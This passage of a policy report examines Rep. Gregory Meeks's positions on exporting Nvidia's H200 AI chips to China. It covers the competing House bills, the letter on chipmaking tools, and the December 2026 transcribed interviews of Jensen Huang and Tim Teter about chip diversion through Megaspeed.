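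Mast warned at the same hearing that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell its chips there freely, so he and Meeks disagreed mostly about whether the conditions would work. Another Republican, Bill Huizenga of Michigan, liked the rule but said its value would depend on the government's willingness to enforce it.

Some of the conditions are easier to verify than others. A laboratory can confirm that a chip is no more powerful than the exporter claims, and officials can check shipment figures against the 50 percent cap. But once the chips are in China, the United States depends heavily on the buyer to report who uses them and for what. The buyer's incentives and the Chinese government's demands may both discourage honest reporting.

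Smuggling is a weaker argument for a ban. The December case involved chips that already faced a presumption of denial, so a near-ban had not stopped smugglers from trying. A complete ban would also need good enforcement, and might raise the price smugglers could charge. But it would be simpler to police, because any H200 in China would be evidence of a violation. Under a licensing system, investigators have to work out whether a chip arrived legally and whether its owner has followed the license's conditions.

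Later events supported Meeks's warning about diversion. Singapore investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia, and Malaysia began investigating whether companies had re-exported chips from its territory. Meeks said Huang, who had previously denied diversion, accepted in December 2026 that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China.

In *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), from House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, Meeks asked why the administration had not carefully vetted and rejected H200 applications, and why it "did not adopt new rules to curb chip smuggling". The first complaint suggests that better conditions would not satisfy him. The second is a fair criticism of the delay, but it does not account for the rule issued two weeks earlier, which added licence requirements for five countries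 specifically because of the risk of diversion. None of the main changes that Morrison Foerster lists reversed the January policy on H200 sales, so Meeks's central disagreement with the administration remained.

### Rivalry and AI safety

Meeks's arguments about chip sales concern military and economic rivalry. He wrote with Krishnamoorthi about preventing Beijing from "winning the AI race", and with Amo about maintaining American superiority. They were not arguing that advanced AI could escape human control whichever country built it. Keeping chips from China might slow Chinese development, but it would not make American systems safer, and an American lead would achieve what Meeks argued for even if those systems were hard to control.

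Meeks has also supported diplomacy with China on AI. He led a call for it with Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs, both California Democrats, on 18 September 2026, days before Xi's state visit to Washington. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats announced the call in *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026). Supporting talks is compatible with restricting chip sales, as governments often negotiate with rivals while denying them sensitive technology. Meeks's support suggests that he sees room for cooperation on AI, but it does not by itself establish his view on loss of control.

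## The chip bills and the Nvidia inquiry

Meeks responded to the H200 approval with a December 2025 bill that would prohibit sales of the most advanced AI chips, including the H200, to China and other "countries of concern". A president who wanted to allow such sales again would have to get the law changed.

### Mast's bill and the January markup

Republicans set the committee's agenda, and on 21 January 2026 it marked up a bill by its chair, Brian Mast, instead. Mast's bill sets two thresholds for chip performance, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. A company would need a Commerce Department licence to export or re-export a chip above the lower threshold, or to transfer it within a foreign country. The bill would prohibit exports of chips above the higher threshold to countries of concern. Congress could also block a licence by passing a joint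 resolution, which Mast compared to the rules for selling military equipment abroad.

The two bills differ most on who decides whether the H200 can be sold. Meeks's bill would have Congress decide in advance, while Mast's would leave the decision to the Commerce Department and give Congress a chance to object. That power would be limited, because the president could veto a joint resolution and probably would to protect a sale he had approved. The review would still improve on the present system, which gives Congress no say over chip licences.

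Democrats, including Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, supported the bill after Mast's side accepted an amendment prohibiting sales to China and other adversaries for two years, according to the Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026). Meeks said this "restricted" tier would keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips out of China for at least two years. BIS already barred those sales, so the amendment would have had little immediate effect. But Trump had just reversed the policy on the H200 without a vote in Congress, and the amendment would have prevented him from doing the same for Blackwell.

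Meeks had sought a ban on H200 sales. He told the committee he wished the bill "directly prohibited" them, but said it would delay them and allow for congressional review. Gabe Amo proposed adding a non-binding statement that selling H200s to China endangered national security, but Republicans voted it down. Mast said the statement would disregard the bill's security conditions on sales.

The committee approved the bill 42 to 2, with Republicans Andy Barr of Kentucky and Rich McCormick of Georgia voting against it. Another Republican, Darrell Issa of California, voted present after warning that Congress "is not a good regulator". Issa wanted to move the congressional review to the start of the application process so that it would not delay production.

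The White House was a bigger obstacle than the committee. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, endorsed a social media claim that the bill "handicaps Trump's ability" to position the United States against China. Although Mast, the committee's chairman, had defended the conditions on H200 sales at a hearing the same month, he replied that Sacks was free to advise the president to sell the chips, but "I advise the opposite". Administration officials had nevertheless given technical help with the version of the bill that the committee adopted.

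### Chipmaking tools

Meeks and Mast agreed more fully on chipmaking equipment. On 9 February, they and six other members from both parties wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ask for tighter controls on it. *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks, Chairman Mast Lead Letter* (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, 2026) gives the full text.

They complained mainly that allied governments controlled some essential tools only when the buyer was a particular Chinese company, so other Chinese buyers could still import them. Dutch sales to China of advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, doubled from 2022 to 2023 and doubled again the next year. The lawmakers wanted allies to impose countrywide controls on every tool and component that China cannot make itself. They also wanted limits on servicing, since many machines already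 in restricted Chinese factories need regular maintenance.

The letter recommended diplomacy first, with deadlines for allies. If they missed the deadlines, it recommended that the United States be ready to act alone, for instance by forbidding American components in tools bound for China. This would put heavy pressure on Dutch and Japanese manufacturers, and the letter did not discuss how their governments might respond.

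The case for countrywide controls was that the United States can check very little inside China. American officials need Beijing's permission to inspect equipment there and may wait weeks or months for it, and Chinese security personnel escort them on their visits. Meeks had made much the same point about H200s in January. By signing the letter, Mast accepted this argument for tools, though it also counts against the conditions he had defended for chips.

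### The April markup

In April 2026 the committee considered a large set of export-control bills and approved six sponsored by Democrats. Meeks's own, H.R. 8289, would require the government to review licence applications within 90 days. The regulations already set a 90-day limit, though some kinds of delay don't count towards it. Meeks complained that American companies were losing sales and jobs because of "historic backlogs" at BIS. A statutory deadline would be harder for BIS to ignore, but the bill might achieve little without more staff to process applications.

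House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats listed the other five:

- Kamlager-Dove's H.R. 4505 would station more export control officers abroad.
- Amo's H.R. 8288 would help companies comply with the controls.
- H.R. 4920, from Jason Crow of Colorado, would modernise BIS's computer systems.
- H.R. 8287, from Greg Stanton of Arizona, would require a State Department report on how well semiconductor controls on China are working.
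- H.R. 8320 concerns American diplomacy on 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, and has little to do with chips.

The bills on officers and computer systems address weak enforcement, which both sides of the H200 argument acknowledge is a problem whether chip sales are banned or licensed. The bills were also easier to agree on because they left open which chips China may buy.

Meeks was less happy with some of the other measures. He said the committee should have heard from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, before voting, and that Congress should not legislate "sweeping or overly detailed technological requirements". This is in tension with his December bill, which would ban a class of chips by law. He may trust BIS to set technical rules in general but not to decide on the H200 under Trump, in which case his objection is partly to the people running the agency.

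### Where the legislation stood in December 2026

The committee had not marked up Meeks's ban when it approved Mast's bill in January. In mid-November Bloomberg reported that a bipartisan bill covering both AI chips and chipmaking equipment could pass within weeks, according to Stanciuc. Bessent thought the legislation unnecessary. Congress had still not settled the matter by 4 December, when Mast and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, were still urging it to pass export-control legislation before the end of the year.

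Supporters of chip controls had earlier tried to pass them through the annual defence bill. Congress dropped a chip provision from the fiscal 2026 bill, according to Roll Call. The provision would have required chip companies to serve American customers before selling abroad. It had supporters in both parties, but Nvidia opposed it.

Bills that have not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. If Democrats win the House, Mast would have to reintroduce his bill as a member of the minority. Meeks, as chair, could give his own ban a markup, though the president would probably veto the bill if it passed.

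### The letter to Trump

Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over his past relationship with a former executive of the cloud company Megaspeed. US officials reportedly suspected that she was a Chinese intelligence agent, which Beijing denies. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November after Trump intervened.

The next day Meeks and the senior Democrats on three other House committees, Frank Pallone, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to Trump. They asked when he first learned of the suspicions, who told him and what he had done to limit the risk, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *House Democrats Demand Answers from Trump on NVIDIA* (2026). They also asked for all communications between senior administration officials and Nvidia's board from the 11 days between the resignation and the reinstatement.

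Trump at first denied that anyone told him of the risk in May, when he took Huang on a trip to China. He later said the concerns "could have been mentioned" but had not made much impact on him. He publicly justified backing Huang by saying US officials believed Huang posed no national security risk, according to ABC News' *Nvidia general counsel faces questions from lawmakers about export controls* (2026).

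Meeks could not force a fuller answer. The law he and Elizabeth Warren had used to request the H200 records would not normally cover a conversation between the White House and a company's directors.

### Did Huang admit that chips were diverted?

On 1 December, Huang sat for a transcribed interview, a closed-door session recorded word for word. The chairs and senior Democrats of the Foreign Affairs Committee and the select committee on China questioned him under oath for nearly 12 hours. That evening Meeks announced that Huang "now agrees that some NVIDIA chips had been diverted to China", contrary to his earlier denials.

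Republicans published a more limited account the same night. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), Huang said he had seen reports of chip smuggling and did not deny that it had occurred. Asked several times, he would not say whether he stood by his 2025 statement that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The Republicans' heading for this item also called it an admission, although not denying the smuggling is weaker than confirming it.

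The committees released the 253-page transcript on 4 December. In a guide to it, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), the chairmen said Huang admitted early in the interview, after repeated questions, that there was evidence of smuggling. According to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times when questioned* (2026), he also told lawmakers that there are "too many points of leakages" because chips pass through so many hands on the way to data centres.

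Huang was more direct in public, telling the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China (Cirrone, 2026, *Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China*). Meeks was therefore right that Huang had given up his denial.

In his opening statement to the House, quoted in Gioino's *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (2026), Huang said that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and that Megaspeed had not diverted any "to the best of my knowledge". On the day of the Senate hearing, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Has Not Sold Restricted Chips to China* (2026) suggested that he had contradicted his House testimony by saying that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to China and that Megaspeed was not diverting them, but this was nearly the same position he had taken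 in the opening statement. Under either statement, chips could still have reached China through other customers, or through resale that Nvidia did not know about.

Huang's admission does not establish that Nvidia broke the law or that Megaspeed diverted anything. US and Singaporean authorities are investigating Megaspeed, which says it conducted "lawful business", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang left many questions unanswered when lawmakers queried Nvidia CEO* (2026). Huang testified that Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed's sites had found no evidence of smuggling. The Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia in its own smuggling investigations, but as a witness, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (2026).

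### Meeks's other claims about the interview

Meeks also said that the administration had asked Nvidia to contribute to Trump's White House ballroom, and that the company had done so shortly before it won permission to sell H200s to China. NPR reported that Nvidia donated $25 million about a month before the approval. Huang testified that the donation and the approval were unrelated. The timing is a good reason to ask questions, but it does not show that Nvidia won the approval by donating.

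Huang told lawmakers that he routinely deleted his text messages, and Meeks inferred that these "likely included" some with Trump. Huang said he could not recall whether he had deleted any from the president. He promised to preserve such messages in future, but that will not help the committee learn what he and Trump discussed before the H200 decision.

Meeks said the White House had advised Huang to be "thoughtful" in his answers, and called this a thinly veiled attempt to limit his testimony. The word alone hardly proves Meeks's claim, since a company's lawyers might give a witness the same advice. Huang acknowledged speaking to Trump after the committee asked him to appear, but said they had not discussed his testimony.

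Meeks had a stronger case when he questioned how the administration had cleared Huang. Meeks said Trump had spoken of a thorough investigation, yet Huang testified that no one from the administration had contacted him or Nvidia's staff. Huang also said he had never had a counterintelligence debriefing about the relationship. Officials could have relied on intelligence they already held, but an inquiry that didn't include questioning Huang would be hard to call thorough. Meeks's statement needs to be read narrowly, however, because Commerce Department investigators had contacted Nvidia about Megaspeed.

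### The Megaspeed records and Teter's interview

In May 2025, those investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, according to a government timeline that Gioino cited. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, although it had never received an "is informed" letter, the formal notice BIS uses to tell a company that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. Hours after Huang's interview, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, ordered Lutnick to preserve the Commerce Department's records on Megaspeed and Nvidia and asked for a list of every "is informed" letter since January 2025.

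The list bears on Meeks's question about why the administration "did not tell NVIDIA about its national security concerns". If BIS never sent a letter about Megaspeed, that would strengthen both his criticism of the administration and Nvidia's defence that it did not know.

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, gave a different date for the end of sales. He told the same four lawmakers on 2 December that he had directed Nvidia to block Megaspeed in October 2025, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026). There may be an innocent explanation, such as an earlier informal block, but the four-month gap is significant for judging how quickly Nvidia reacted.

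After Teter's testimony, Meeks doubted that anyone ran compliance at Nvidia. Huang had testified that Teter was responsible for it. Meeks told reporters that Teter denied this and described a group of about 52 people with no clear line of reporting (Paoletto, 2026, *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang*). Mast agreed that the two men had contradicted each other. Nvidia replied that Teter's testimony "builds upon" Huang's and that Teter had described steps to strengthen its safeguards. The company had begun looking for a chief compliance officer on 17 November.

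Meeks also said the former Megaspeed executive had asked Huang for a job at Nvidia during the May trip to China, but according to the Republican summary, she approached a group of Nvidia employees, without success. The committees released the 183-page transcript of Teter's interview on 7 December, according to CBS News' *House lawmakers release transcript of Nvidia general counsel Tim Teter interview* (2026).

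The most important testimony for export policy concerned the H200 conditions. Republicans reported that Kessler sent Teter a draft around early 2026. Teter passed it to Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, and collected their edits. At Kessler's request, Teter also presented the companies' position on a call with several US agencies.

Republicans claimed in their heading for this item that "Chinese military companies" had helped write the conditions. Their summary shows that Chinese companies commented on a draft, but it does not identify any edit that the government accepted. BIS had some reason to find out whether buyers would accept its terms. Even so, the companies were commenting on rules meant to restrain them, while export-control law did not require BIS to seek comments from the American public. Meeks had asked in January whether the administration would choose the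 right customers, and it now appears that prospective customers also had input on the conditions.

### Plans for further questioning

Huang promised to return to the committee and to make other Nvidia employees available. He was due to appear before the House Intelligence Committee in a classified session on 10 December, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said 'I don't know' 122 times* (2026). Jim Himes of Connecticut, who will chair the Intelligence Committee under the new majority, has asked whether the government ever opened a serious counterintelligence investigation.

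Meeks has said the interview was "just the start" of oversight of the administration. His unanswered questions are mostly for officials, not Nvidia: why they approved H200 licences, why they were slow to act on smuggling, and what they told the company's board. Mast and Moolenaar focused more on Huang, whom they accused of "willful blindness". As chair, Meeks could subpoena Lutnick, Kessler and Commerce Department documents in 2027. Trump's own communications would be harder to obtain because the White House could claim privilege.
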